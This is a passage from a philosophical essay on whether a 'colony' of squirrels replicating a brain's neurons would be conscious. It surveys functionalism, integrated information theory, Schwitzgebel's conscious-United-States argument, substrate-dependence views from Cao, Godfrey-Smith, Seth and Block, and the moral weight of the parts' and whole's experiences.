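- **The weak claim:** swapping neurons for squirrels changes which experiences exist in the system, without changing its behaviour.
- **The strong claim:** the swap changes the mind of the whole.

The argument for the weak claim is short.

1. No neuron in your brain is ever hungry or afraid of hawks.
2. Squirrels sometimes are, and they go on having such experiences while they work.
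3. So the colony can contain experiences that your brain didn't.

Anyone who grants that squirrels have experiences must accept that the squirrels in the colony have them, whatever the colony as a whole feels, unless she thinks that a squirrel loses its experiences when it joins.

A functionalist can accept the weak claim without giving up claim B. On her view, a squirrel's hunger depends on the causal structure inside the squirrel, which is finer than the neuron-for-neuron pattern the colony shares with your brain. Two colonies could match flag for flag while the squirrels in one were well fed and those in the other were starving. So in this modest sense, implementation can matter to experience when behaviour stays the same.

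Even if the squirrels have experiences, it doesn't follow that they change the colony's own experience, as the strong claim says. A woman in late pregnancy may be carrying a baby that has experiences, but this alone doesn't change what she feels. The strong claim needs a further principle, either that the squirrels' feelings become part of what the colony feels or that their having minds prevents the colony from having one.

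Roelofs defends the possibility of the first kind of link. He argues that conscious subjects, if they are related in the right way, can make up a single larger consciousness while remaining conscious themselves. The colony's experience of a burn might then be accompanied by billions of small hungers. But the colony could never report the hunger, because it never affects the flags.

There is also an argument that the colony couldn't share a squirrel's hunger at all. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, attributes it to Basile, who holds that each part of an experience takes some of its character from the rest, so that coffee in Naples never tastes exactly like coffee in Edinburgh. Hunger felt alongside a burned hand would then differ from the squirrel's hunger on its own, so the two couldn't be a single experience. Mørch calls this a powerful argument but says its premise is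 open to doubt. Even if the argument works, it rules out only shared feelings, so the squirrel could still feel its hunger while the colony felt the burn.

### Putnam's bar and Block's tiny aliens

The second kind of link has had more supporters. In his 1967 essay *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. On his view, any organism that can feel pain must have a certain kind of functional organisation, describable by a machine table. He added that no such organism can be divided into parts that separately have this kind of organisation. His only stated reason was to rule out swarms of bees as single feelers of pain.

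If squirrels can feel pain, then by Putnam's theory each of them has the right kind of organisation for pain, and a colony made of such parts can't feel pain itself. A brain made of water pipes has no such parts, so it still might feel pain. The colony and the pipes have the same causal structure at the neuron grain, so Putnam's addition makes claim B false. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, objects that Putnam doesn't explain why it would be absurd for a swarm to feel pain, or why no swarm could evolve to do so.

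Block points out that the rule is ambiguous. If it applies only when every part can feel, it doesn't exclude his robot, whose mechanical body can't feel, or the squirrel brain, whose lamps and levers can't. If it applies when any part can feel, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites can't feel pain. The best version seems to exclude only systems in which parts with this organisation play a crucial role in giving the whole its own organisation. That would exclude the squirrel brain but not pregnant women.

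Block's counterexample to this version starts in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are much smaller than our elementary particles. These people discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships behave just as the particles would. The result is a huge mass of what seems to be oxygen, carbon and so on. You arrive without knowing any of this, grow food in it and breathe it. Since your body exchanges molecules with its surroundings, within a few years you consist mostly of tiny people in spaceships.

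They have minds, and your organisation depends on what they do, so Putnam's rule implies that you can no longer feel pain. Block thinks you obviously still can. Your synapses work by the same electrochemical mechanisms as before, and no known neurophysiological or psychological test would find any difference in you.

Block's example is convincing because it changes so little, but that also limits what it shows about squirrels. The tiny aliens replace your particles and leave your neurons in place, whereas the squirrels replace the neurons. Someone who thinks experience needs neurons can therefore agree with Block about the aliens and still deny that the colony feels anything. Schwitzgebel retells the story with tiny organisms that each play the role of one neuron, but this is a smaller version of the squirrel brain, and anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. Block's example does show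 that minds in the parts needn't prevent a mind in the whole, so if the colony feels nothing, it is probably because the colony lacks something.

### The system with the greatest Φ

IIT's exclusion rule also bars conscious beings from having conscious parts, but it works by comparing Φ, IIT's measure of integration. Among systems that share parts, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Any larger or smaller system that overlaps with it has no experience of its own.

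Each squirrel's brain is part of the colony, and integrated information theory says that when two systems overlap, only the one with the higher Φ can be conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each squirrel's brain has a Φ of 60 and the colony has a Φ of 40. The 86 billion squirrels would then have their own experiences, but no one would feel pain in the burned hand, even though the mouth would describe the burn in detail. A brain made of pipes with the same Φ of 40 would feel something, because none of its parts would have a higher Φ. If the colony's Φ were 80, however, the colony would be conscious and the squirrels on duty would feel nothing, though they would still shiver and eat their nuts.

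Nobody can actually calculate these values of Φ. If we treat each squirrel as a single element, the colony has the same pattern as your brain at the neuron grain, so the two should have the same Φ at that grain, presumably higher than that of a squirrel's brain. But IIT compares systems at every grain. If Φ is highest at some finer grain, such as the parts of neurons, each squirrel's brain might have a higher Φ than the colony, because it has all the fine detail of a real brain, while the colony copies nothing smaller than a whole neuron.

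The strong claim therefore needs exclusion, which implies that the squirrels and the colony cannot both have experiences. If the colony has experiences, the squirrels lose theirs, and the argument for the weak claim fails at its second premise.

Tononi's earlier version of this rule excluded a system only if it was part of a larger, more tightly integrated one, as Schwitzgebel explains in *Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection* (2012). Under that version, the colony could have been conscious even if each squirrel was more tightly integrated than the colony was.

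Supporters defend the rule partly by introspection. Albantakis and Tononi say that a conscious entity must be definite and specify its own borders. In an example of Tononi's, someone at a piano sees his hands and a blue book, and doesn't also have a second experience of the same scene in black and white. But Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds it unclear how the rule about physical systems relates to this observation about experience. The argument may have a gap because, as Blackmon (2021) points out in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, the pianist can tell us what he isn't experiencing, but not whether another system in his head is experiencing it. If a slightly smaller part of his brain saw the scene without colour, he would have no way of noticing.

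Blackmon's main objection is that exclusion makes experience depend on irrelevant facts about a system's surroundings. He compares having the highest Φ to being the most attractive person at a party, which you can stop being when someone else walks in. We can adapt his argument to the case in which the colony has a higher Φ than any of its squirrels, so a squirrel on duty feels nothing. If we put an exact duplicate of that squirrel in a laboratory, and a machine sends its eyes the same light that reaches the first squirrel's eyes, the two brains go through the same states for as long as this continues. But the duplicate is bored while the first squirrel feels nothing, because the duplicate isn't part of anything with a higher Φ.

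If exclusion is true, you could also infer from the fact that you are conscious that no larger system containing your brain, however far it extends, has a higher Φ than you do.

Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the country becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. Under the exclusion rule, all the voters would lose consciousness at once, though they would go on talking and behaving as before. Because the country's integration either exceeds that of a voter's brain or doesn't, there should be a point at which adding one voter causes this loss.

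Tononi also defends exclusion as simpler, because it leaves fewer conscious things in the world. Blackmon answers that it leaves more kinds of thing, since physically identical squirrels can differ in whether they feel anything. An IIT supporter could accept this and say, as Mørch suggests some theorists might, that being conscious depends partly on what lies outside the conscious system. This view is consistent, but it fits badly with IIT's starting point that a conscious system exists for itself.

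### Could a country be conscious?

Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who hold that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised, should be ready to accept minds made of other minds.

1. Rabbits are conscious, so a system doesn't need to be very clever to have experiences.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours.
3. Some possible aliens of this kind have scattered parts, or parts with minds of their own.
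4. So neither gaps between the parts nor minds in the parts can rule out experience in the whole.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains special, and has them to at least the same degree as a rabbit.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

For the third step, he describes "supersquids", whose brains lie mostly in a thousand detachable limbs that signal to one another with light. He also describes "antheads", which look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The antheads love Shakespeare's plays, although no individual insect has heard of him. They can talk with people, but they think about ten times more slowly than we do.

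For the fifth step, he estimates how much information passes between Americans. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive comes from other people, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections. He adds that the country uses information to pursue goals, as when it defends itself, watches for asteroids, counts its people and argues with other countries.

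These numbers are generous, since most of what reaches the eye goes no further, though Schwitzgebel says the same is true of much that passes between neurons. It is easier to argue that the colony is conscious than that the United States is, because the colony is organised like your brain and nobody has shown that the United States is organised like any animal's. A materialist who accepts the argument about the United States should therefore accept that the colony is conscious too, and one who rejects it may still have good reason to think the colony is conscious.

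An objection that Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it, may apply to the country but not to the squirrel brain. The objection is that the country's abilities may come mainly from how clever its people are, and only slightly from how they are connected. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit also relies on clever subsystems, such as the one that spots snakes. No squirrel can tell a burn from a birthday, so the colony's ability to do so must come from how the squirrels are connected.

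François Kammerer (2015) tried to block the conclusion about the United States with a narrower rule than Putnam's, which Schwitzgebel (2016) quotes and replies to in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*. Roughly, a whole isn't conscious if it seems conscious only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about the whole that their jobs require. The rule is meant to exclude the United States, because citizens vote, enlist and pay taxes partly because they think about their country. It also excludes a car that avoids pedestrians because a driver is steering it.

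Kammerer's rule allows the antheads to be conscious, and it should allow the squirrel brain to be conscious too. A squirrel watches three flags and wants an acorn, and it doesn't know that there is a colony with a hand. Cuda's homunculi are a harder case, because they understand brains and might need to think about Fred's brain to do their jobs.

Schwitzgebel answers with the case of Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and manages its video feeds from part of an ocean trench. On Monday, Leo doesn't know that the group is conscious. On Tuesday he finds out, but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, and only the thought that the group would go partly blind keeps him working. By Thursday he has cheered up and no longer needs that thought to keep going. The feeds are the same all week, but Kammerer's rule seems to imply that the group loses its experience of that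 part of the trench on Wednesday and gets it back on Thursday.

Kammerer could say that Leo's thought isn't required on Wednesday, since someone else could do the job without it. But by that standard, no citizen's job requires conscious thoughts about the country, because Kammerer accepts that beings with no experience could in principle behave exactly as citizens do.

Leo's case has the same weakness as the fading qualia argument. It counts against Kammerer only if we find it hard to believe that experience could come and go without affecting the group's behaviour, and some people don't. Schwitzgebel also challenges Kammerer's reason for the rule, which is that we shouldn't credit a group with a mind if its members' thoughts already explain what it does. By that reasoning, we shouldn't credit people with minds if their cells explain what they do. And sometimes a group-level explanation is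 simpler. Saying that an army landed on a certain beach because it offered the clearest path to the capital is much easier than describing what every private was thinking.

### Are there several minds in an ordinary brain?

If your brain contains smaller conscious systems, a rule that conscious beings can't have conscious parts would imply that you aren't conscious. The argument that your brain does contain such systems is that some parts of it would be conscious if they worked alone, and that these parts don't lose their experience by belonging to something larger.

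Blackmon's best evidence comes from the Wada test, in which doctors put one half of the brain to sleep and then the other, to find out where a patient's language and memory are. One patient reported looking at objects while the left half was asleep and finding that every word was on the tip of the tongue. Blackmon argues that the sleeping left half can't have noticed this loss, so the right half probably did, perhaps with some deeper structures. To notice that you have lost your words, you seem to need some earlier experience of having them. He concludes that the right half was probably already conscious while the whole brain was conscious too.

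Alternatively, there may be a single conscious system that shrinks to the waking half and then expands again. Blackmon objects that the right half would then be remembering experiences it never had, or remembering what it was like to be something else. The second possibility is not so strange, because the right half helped the whole brain form its memories and could keep some of them without having been a separate subject at the time. So the Wada test fits either view.

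Mørch describes other cases that philosophers have interpreted as partly shared experience. After surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, a patient may say one answer aloud while the left hand points to another. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins whose heads and brains are joined. Tatiana can see what reaches both of Krista's eyes, and Krista can see what reaches one of Tatiana's.

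Mørch also points out that most theories of consciousness imply overlapping minds unless they add a rule against them. If a global workspace is enough for consciousness, the same workspace without any one of its neurons should be enough too. Blackmon goes further in *Minds and Material Composition* (2010), arguing that if only the pattern of firing matters, a neuron in someone else's head that happens to fire in step with one of yours could take its place in yet another collection of neurons with your experience.

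A functionalist can resist some of this, because a patch of visual cortex isn't connected to a hand or a mouth in the way a whole brain is. However complicated the patch is, it may not have the causal roles that pain or hunger requires. This objection doesn't apply to squirrels, since each one has its own eyes, paws and stomach. So we have much better reason to think there are minds inside the colony than to think there are extra minds inside your head.

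### A delighted whole and frightened squirrels

Suppose it is your birthday and the colony is running your body. Your friends have brought a cake, and the words "this is the happiest afternoon of my life" come out of your mouth, sincerely as far as anyone can tell. Out on the grass, the squirrels are exhausted from working since dawn without a rest, and afraid because a hawk is circling, but they are so well trained that they still raise every flag on time.

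A being has welfare if things can go well or badly for it. If only beings with experiences have welfare, then whose welfare counts depends on which beings have experiences.

| View | The whole's delight | The squirrels' fear |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, with conscious parts allowed | Counts | Counts |
| Organicism | Nothing to count | Counts |
| Putnam's bar | Nothing to count | Counts |
| IIT, if the squirrels have the higher Φ | Nothing to count | Counts |
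| IIT, if the colony has the higher Φ | Counts, if the whole feels delight | Nothing to count while they work |

In the middle three rows, the decision is easy. Nobody is enjoying the cake and 86 billion animals are suffering, so we should send them home. In the first row, someone does enjoy the cake, but even if each squirrel's fear mattered only a millionth as much as that person's delight, the squirrels' combined fear would matter 86,000 times as much. Yet sending them home would also end the life of a conscious person who wants to go on living. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one to spare many from suffering will look for an alternative, such as using more squirrels on shorter shifts, though on some views changing the squirrels at each post may itself affect the whole's experience.

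The last row implies that the squirrels feel nothing while they tremble and pant at work, but may feel all their exhaustion and fear at once when they stop. Keeping them at work would therefore act as an anaesthetic. We couldn't tell by watching a squirrel whether it was suffering, because it would behave the same way in either case.

If overlapping systems can all be conscious, counting minds raises a further problem. The colony minus any one squirrel would probably be conscious too, so there might be billions of overlapping, delighted colonies to weigh against the frightened squirrels. Mørch reports Simon's argument that counting this way would give people with more neurons a higher moral status, which Simon finds absurd. Roelofs and Sebo reply that the number of experiences may be what matters, and that overlapping subjects can share a single experience. Segal (2025) discusses another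 reply by Roelofs, that we should count almost identical subjects as one, and says he doesn't understand why we should.

If either reply works, all the nearly identical wholes have only one delight between them. But neither reply reduces the squirrels' suffering in the same way, because the squirrels don't overlap and one squirrel's fear isn't part of its neighbour's, so there are still 86 billion frightened animals.

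## Whether it matters what the parts are made of

Replacing a neuron with a squirrel adds an animal that can be hungry or afraid. It also removes much of what the neuron did, because a squirrel that only raises and lowers a flag copies only the firing. If anything else neurons do matters to experience, the colony might feel nothing, or something unlike what you feel, even though every flag goes up on time.

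### What a flag leaves out

Brain cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP. When ATP breaks down in the fluid between cells, it leaves adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire. According to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022), adenosine seems to be one of the main reasons mammals get sleepier the longer they stay awake. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking the receptors that adenosine acts on.

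The squirrels could copy this roughly. Squirrel S from earlier counts P's flag as 2, Q's as 1 and R's as minus 2, and raises its own when the total reaches 1, so P's flag is enough by itself. Suppose that every squirrel also throws a nutshell into a shared ditch whenever it raises its flag, and that somebody clears the ditch when the body sleeps. S needs one more point for every thousand shells in the ditch. With two thousand shells, S needs a total of 3, so it raises its flag only if P's and Q's are up and R's is down.

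The effects of coffee and alcohol are harder to copy. The colony is connected to the body only through nerves, but an ordinary brain also receives chemicals from the blood. If the body drinks three cups of coffee or a bottle of wine, the squirrels' rules stay the same, and the body won't behave as yours would. The basic set-up therefore needs a gauge on the blood supply, with its readings posted where the squirrels can see them.

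Exact timing matters too. At many synapses, a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about twenty milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A squirrel that raised its flag slightly late could weaken a connection that should have grown stronger, and the colony would then learn something different from the same events. In a colony running two hundred times slower than a brain, the twenty milliseconds become four seconds, but the squirrels still have to keep the same relative timing.

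A neuron's voltage also rises and falls when the neuron isn't firing, and when many neurons do this together, electrodes can detect the rhythms as brain waves. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes experiments on fruit flies that connect these rhythms with attention. In 2003, the neuroscientist Bruno van Swinderen and a colleague moved an object through a fly's field of view and recorded a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second, along with a slower wave. The faster rhythm depended on the object's shape and on reward, while the slower wave didn't respond to reward. In a sleep-like state, only the faster rhythm became much weaker.

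In 2020, researchers in van Swinderen's lab showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one, and its flicker rate showed up in their brain activity. The researchers then paired the smaller object with a reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. The flies became more likely to attend to that object, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronised with its flicker.

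These experiments show that the rhythm accompanies attention, but not that it does anything beyond what individual neurons do. The neurons might produce both the rhythm and the attention, as fans jumping at a match can make a stand shake without the shaking affecting the score. But the brain's electric field does affect when neurons fire, so the rhythm may have effects of its own.

A replacement for a neuron would therefore have to respond to electric fields. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that it would also have to deal with the gas nitric oxide, glial cells and slow changes inside the cell, among other things. For each of these, we can think of something squirrels could do instead.

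| In the brain | What it does | What squirrels could do |
|---|---|---|
| Electric fields | Affect when nearby neurons fire | Hold flags at any height, and respond to the average height nearby |
| Nitric oxide | Passes through cell membranes and acts inside other cells | Blow a whistle that every squirrel in the area can hear |
| Glial cells | Support neurons and influence what they do | Work with stewards who adjust their thresholds |
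| Slow changes inside a cell | Build up without making it fire at once | Keep a private tally that eventually changes the rule |

### A dilemma about the details

Anyone who thinks that one of these details matters to experience has to say whether it also affects behaviour.

- If it does, a colony without it won't behave as you do, so it isn't a true copy. A true copy must include the detail, by means of nutshells if necessary, and the detail then becomes part of the colony's causal structure.
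- If it doesn't, nothing that anybody says or does could ever show that it matters to experience. It is then hard to see what reason we could have for thinking so.

Defenders of claim B can't rely too heavily on the second half of this dilemma, because it counts as much against the view that the wiring between neurons matters as against the view that the chemistry inside them does.

The first half of the dilemma has a gap. The nutshells affect the flags as adenosine affects firing, but there is no adenosine in the ditch. A copy can reproduce everything a chemical does to the other parts without containing the chemical. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether that is good enough, so the dilemma can't settle the question.

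### Could anything but a neuron do the job?

Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share psychological properties. Cao thinks this is much less likely than it once seemed, because a part's function limits what it can be made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel give the example of a hard drive, which can be magnetic or optical but can't be made of cheese. If neurons do as many things as neuroscientists now think, perhaps only something very like a neuron could do them all.

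*Is the mind a program?*, an online essay that uses Cao's work, finds four ways in her account that ATP can affect neurons' signals. ATP carries waves of calcium between glial cells, and these waves influence neurons. It also breaks down into adenosine. Cells make cyclic AMP from ATP, and this can change, in less than a second, how a neuron responds to the next stimulus. Cyclic AMP also helps control the calcium that determines how much transmitter a neuron releases. The movement of ATP depends on temperature, electric fields and the channels in cell membranes, so if the squirrels have to keep track of ATP, they may have to keep track of all these too.

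The essay also suggests why the workings of the mind might not be separate from the chemistry of brain cells. Engineers keep programs separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines. No brain has ever had to run another brain's mind, so brains were under no selection pressure to keep mind and chemistry separate.

A commenter replied that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, and that the brain may have enough redundancy to carry on as before. The essay's author conceded that the case for any one mechanism is weak, but said there are so many that at least one probably matters. If there were ten, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 per cent. But the chances may not be independent, because a brain with enough redundancy to cope without one mechanism might cope without most of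 the others.

Cao's argument is a stronger objection to replacing a brain gradually than to the finished colony. A squirrel whose neighbours are still neurons must give off real nitric oxide and respond to real adenosine. Once all the neurons are gone, the squirrels can use whistles and nutshells instead, provided these change their responses in the right way. So even if a person's brain couldn't be replaced with squirrels one neuron at a time, it might still be possible to build a squirrel brain from scratch.

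Cao could answer that whistles and nutshells don't do everything the chemicals do, and that a mind may depend on what they leave out. Whether or not she says this, she is denying that the squirrel brain is possible, not that it would be conscious if it existed.

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, he says, that is a tiny but real difference in what the system does. Two systems can only be more or less similar. As squirrels replaced neurons, small differences would add up, and we would have no reason to assume that experience stayed the same.

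Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so any neuron might have fired slightly earlier or later than it did. On his view, a replacement only has to respond within the range of what the neuron might have done. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so differences compound over time, and comparing single responses misses this.

We can extend Chalmers's reply to cover whole histories. If each squirrel's delays vary in the same random way as those of the neuron it replaces, and it learns in the same way, then anything the colony does in a year is something your brain might have done. A squirrel that is always late would fail this test even if each delay was small enough to be normal, because a neuron would be very unlikely to respond late a thousand times in a row by chance.

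Godfrey-Smith denies that a perfect squirrel brain is possible, but his argument allows for imperfect ones and doesn't show that they would feel nothing. Your own brain works slightly differently today from how it worked last week, and you still feel pain.

### Patterns across the whole brain

Godfrey-Smith has a separate reason to doubt that a colony with simple flags would be conscious. He conjectures that experience depends on a combination of the targeted connections between cells in a nervous system and the large-scale patterns of electrical activity that spread more diffusely. This colony copies only the connections.

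He thinks this combination could help explain what experience is like. At any moment, you are attending to something, with other things in the background, a sense of your body, and a mood that colours all of it. If everything from touch to tiredness can disturb the brain's patterns of activity, it is less surprising that these things come together in one overall feeling. The similarity is suggestive, but it is only a similarity between two descriptions. A national economy also has an overall state that many different things can disturb, and few people think it has experiences.

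A modified colony might meet Godfrey-Smith's condition. If the flags can stop at any height, and each squirrel responds to the average height around it, waves of half-raised flags could spread across the grass and affect millions of squirrels at once. Godfrey-Smith allows that a conscious system might not have to be alive or be made of the same materials as us, but he says it must really have such patterns and not just model them. The colony would really have these waves, but he might still find them too unlike a brain's electrical activity. He would then have to say which physical differences matter.

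His condition is otherwise easy to meet. Flies have these patterns with about 200,000 neurons, and the tiny freshwater animal *Hydra* has them with a few thousand at most. He thinks ordinary computers lack them, whatever program they run.

### Being alive

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He accepts that life might not need carbon. He doesn't claim that a conscious artefact is impossible, but argues that it might have to be more like a living thing than today's computers are.

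Part of his case is that brains may do things that aren't computations in the standard sense. Standard computation depends on the order of the steps but not on how long they take. It also leaves out processes such as metabolism, which need particular materials. These points apply more clearly to the squirrel with the ledger than to the colony. The squirrel could take a second or a century over each row of the ledger without changing the computation. In the colony, the squirrels watch one another, and there are real delays between their signals, which we can set in the same proportions as a brain's.

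The squirrels are alive, but that doesn't make the colony a living thing, any more than a town is alive because people live in it. One possible mark of life is autopoiesis, in which a system produces and maintains its own parts. Your brain helps do this by making you eat. In the basic set-up, somebody brings the squirrels nuts whatever the body does, so the colony doesn't feed itself by controlling the body.

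Suppose instead that the squirrels eat only the nuts that the body gathers for them. The colony now has to control the body well or the squirrels will die. It seems odd that the source of the nuts could determine whether a burned hand hurts, if all the flags go up and down as they would have anyway. A supporter of Seth could say that the colony now has something to lose, but she would still need to explain how that produces a feeling.

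On Seth's view, the colony could exist but wouldn't be conscious unless it counted as a living system in its own right. Pober and Schwitzgebel object that he gives no clear positive grounds for treating autopoiesis as a strict requirement. They add that systems made of many different materials could probably meet such an abstract requirement. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner also argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

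### The role and the mechanism

Block's recent work directly addresses the gap in the dilemma. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is whatever carries it out. For example, gears and electronic circuits can both carry out the role of adding. Block asks whether the roles that go with consciousness must have a particular kind of realizer. The nutshells are a different realizer of the role that adenosine plays.

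In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said he cares about mechanisms, not materials. Neurons work by moving ions such as potassium and calcium, and he thinks different ions might do just as well if the mechanism was similar. He accepted Carroll's analogy that it might matter whether something adds with an abacus or an electronic computer, but not whether the abacus is iron or wood.

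Block also compares consciousness with freezing and reasoning. A machine can simulate a liquid freezing without anything in the machine turning solid. Reasoning may be different, since a machine that goes through all the right steps is arguably reasoning. Block says we don't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning.

He therefore doesn't need to deny that the squirrel brain is possible, and he doesn't claim to know that it would feel nothing. He says we have to generalise from ourselves to decide whether an unfamiliar being is conscious, and that we could generalise either from our computations or from the mechanisms underneath them. He gives each approach a 50 per cent chance of being right. They lead to different conclusions about the colony, because it shares our computations but not our mechanisms.

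Godfrey-Smith is most interested in how neurons switch between electrical signals inside the cell and chemical signals between cells, though he calls the importance of this switching a speculation. He mentions comb jellies, sea animals that at one stage of life have an almost entirely electrical nervous system, and suggests that this arrangement was an evolutionary dead end. He thinks the reason may be simple engineering, since a purely chemical brain would be slow and a purely electrical one would be hard to rewire through learning. Even if that is why brains use both, we still have no explanation of what switching between them has to do with how anything feels.

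It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism. Described abstractly, the colony does what neurons do, because it switches between two kinds of signal. Light passes between the squirrels, and nerve impulses pass within them. Block needs a description detailed enough to exclude the squirrels but not so detailed that it excludes neurons with different ions. Like the defender of claim B, he has to choose a level of detail and justify it.

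A functionalist might object that each mechanism consists of further roles, such as the job a potassium channel does in making a neuron fire. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block replies that if we keep breaking mechanisms down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that experience depends on the non-computational part.

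### The Copernican argument

Pober and Schwitzgebel think that consciousness can occur in very different materials, and they argue for this from the size of the universe. They accept that the gradual replacement argument fails, because nobody could replace neurons with chips and keep everything that matters to behaviour.

**There are at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.** A species is behaviourally sophisticated if its members pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whether or not they feel anything. In one survey of scientific estimates, the median was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one per billion galaxies, which gives about a thousand across roughly a trillion galaxies. Even this could be too many, since some astrobiologists think we may be alone.

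**These species have substantially different substrates.** Life on Earth builds proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that would work about as well by some measures. In clouds of sulphuric acid, life might have carbon chains with a lot of silicon attached. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason that only our chemistry could produce large animals with fast, adaptable signalling cells.

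**Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.** Copernicus taught us not to assume that the Earth has a special place. Similarly, Pober and Schwitzgebel say, we shouldn't assume without evidence that we are special among sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2 per cent of them were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. Suppose that at least 20 per cent, or at least 200 species, are conscious. It would be another strange piece of luck if they all shared our chemistry.

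The appeal to luck is the weakest part of the argument. Any species that has experiences and wonders about them will find that it is one of the conscious ones, whether those make up 2 per cent or 90 per cent of the total. We can therefore infer little about the percentage from the fact that we are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel present their principle as a default that evidence could overturn, and it is more plausible as a rule about where to begin than as a calculation of odds.

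Even if the argument works, it may not support the claim that the squirrel brain is conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel count two substrates as substantially different if their basic chemical building blocks differ. Squirrels have the same building blocks as we do, so by this measure the colony and your brain have the same substrate. An alien with silicon in its proteins has a different one, even if its cells are much like neurons, with electric fields and a metabolism. Godfrey-Smith, Seth and Block could all accept that this alien is conscious and still doubt that the colony is.

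Pober and Schwitzgebel expect different chemistry to lead to different cells and brains, and they note that many molluscs' neurons have a different form from ours. They also think that if some sophisticated beings aren't conscious, those beings should lack some important ability. The colony can do everything you can, but it is a copy, like Block's robot, so its abilities are weaker evidence of experience than those of a species that evolved independently.

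Their distinction between humanlike experience and experience of any kind is more useful here. If squirrels can't copy neurons exactly, the colony might not feel your burn, but it could still feel something. Claim B doesn't apply to an inexact copy, so a colony with strange experiences of its own wouldn't refute the claim.

Until we have a reason to think otherwise, Pober would assume that current computer chips can't support consciousness. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule them out because of what they're made of.

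### Which link with biology would settle it?

"Consciousness depends on biology" can mean several things. In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness (Saad 2024) reviews these meanings to find the one that matters most to whether a machine could have experiences. Saad chooses what he calls the biological requirement, the claim that under our laws of nature, nothing has an experience without having a biological state.

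This claim is weaker than saying that every experience is a biological state, or that biological states are sufficient for experience. It allows for hybrid views, on which experience depends partly on biology and partly on something else, such as functional organisation. It also allows for what Saad calls tethering views. On one of these, experience depends only on functional organisation, but nothing except a living brain can have the right organisation.

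Cao's argument fits a tethering view, on which the squirrel brain can't exist. On a hybrid view, it could exist but would lack the biological part of what experience needs. Both views imply that experience has a biological requirement, which would rule out experience in a brain made of water pipes or chips with no biological states.

Requiring biological states for experience doesn't settle whether the squirrel colony has any, because the colony is full of biological states. The squirrels digest nuts, grow fur and fire neurons of their own. To rule out experience in the colony, we would need a narrower requirement, perhaps that living processes must carry the signals between the parts as well as keep the parts alive. Saad didn't need to decide this because he was asking about machines.

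### Can evidence from brains separate the two?

Anaesthetics don't show whether experience depends on roles or mechanisms, because they change both together. An anaesthetic acts on molecules in the membranes of neurons, and the patient stops feeling the surgeon's knife, but the neurons also stop responding to one another in the usual way. Saad makes the general point that even if some neural state correlated perfectly with consciousness in every human, the functional state that accompanies it might do so too.

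Comparing anaesthetics may help a little. Propofol and ketamine act mainly on different receptors, but either can leave a patient unresponsive. If patients lost consciousness only when a certain kind of communication between brain areas broke down, whichever receptor the drug acted on, that would be evidence against tying experience to one receptor. It still wouldn't show that squirrels could carry out that communication, because both drugs act on living neurons.

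Electric fields raise a similar problem. Block told Godfrey-Smith that modern lighting constantly exposes us to flicker, which might affect the brain's rhythms, and asked why we don't notice if those rhythms matter so much to experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question. The flicker may be too weak or at the wrong frequency, but he needs an answer because he thinks the rhythms are involved in attention and sleep.

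Suppose we could cancel the electric field in a woman's visual cortex while she looked at a tomato. If some of her neurons then fired differently and she said the red had gone dull, we would have changed the role as well as the mechanism. If they all fired as before, she would say the tomato looked the same, whatever had happened to her experience. The experiment could still weaken Godfrey-Smith's case, because he would lose much of his evidence if cancelling the rhythms never affected attention or anything else people did. But it couldn't test the view that a mechanism can matter to experience without affecting what people do.

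We could also give an anaesthetic to the body the squirrels control. If the squirrels read the gauge on its blood supply correctly, most of the flags stay down and the body goes limp. A functionalist will say that the pain has stopped, but someone who thinks the colony never felt pain will expect the same flags and the same limp body.
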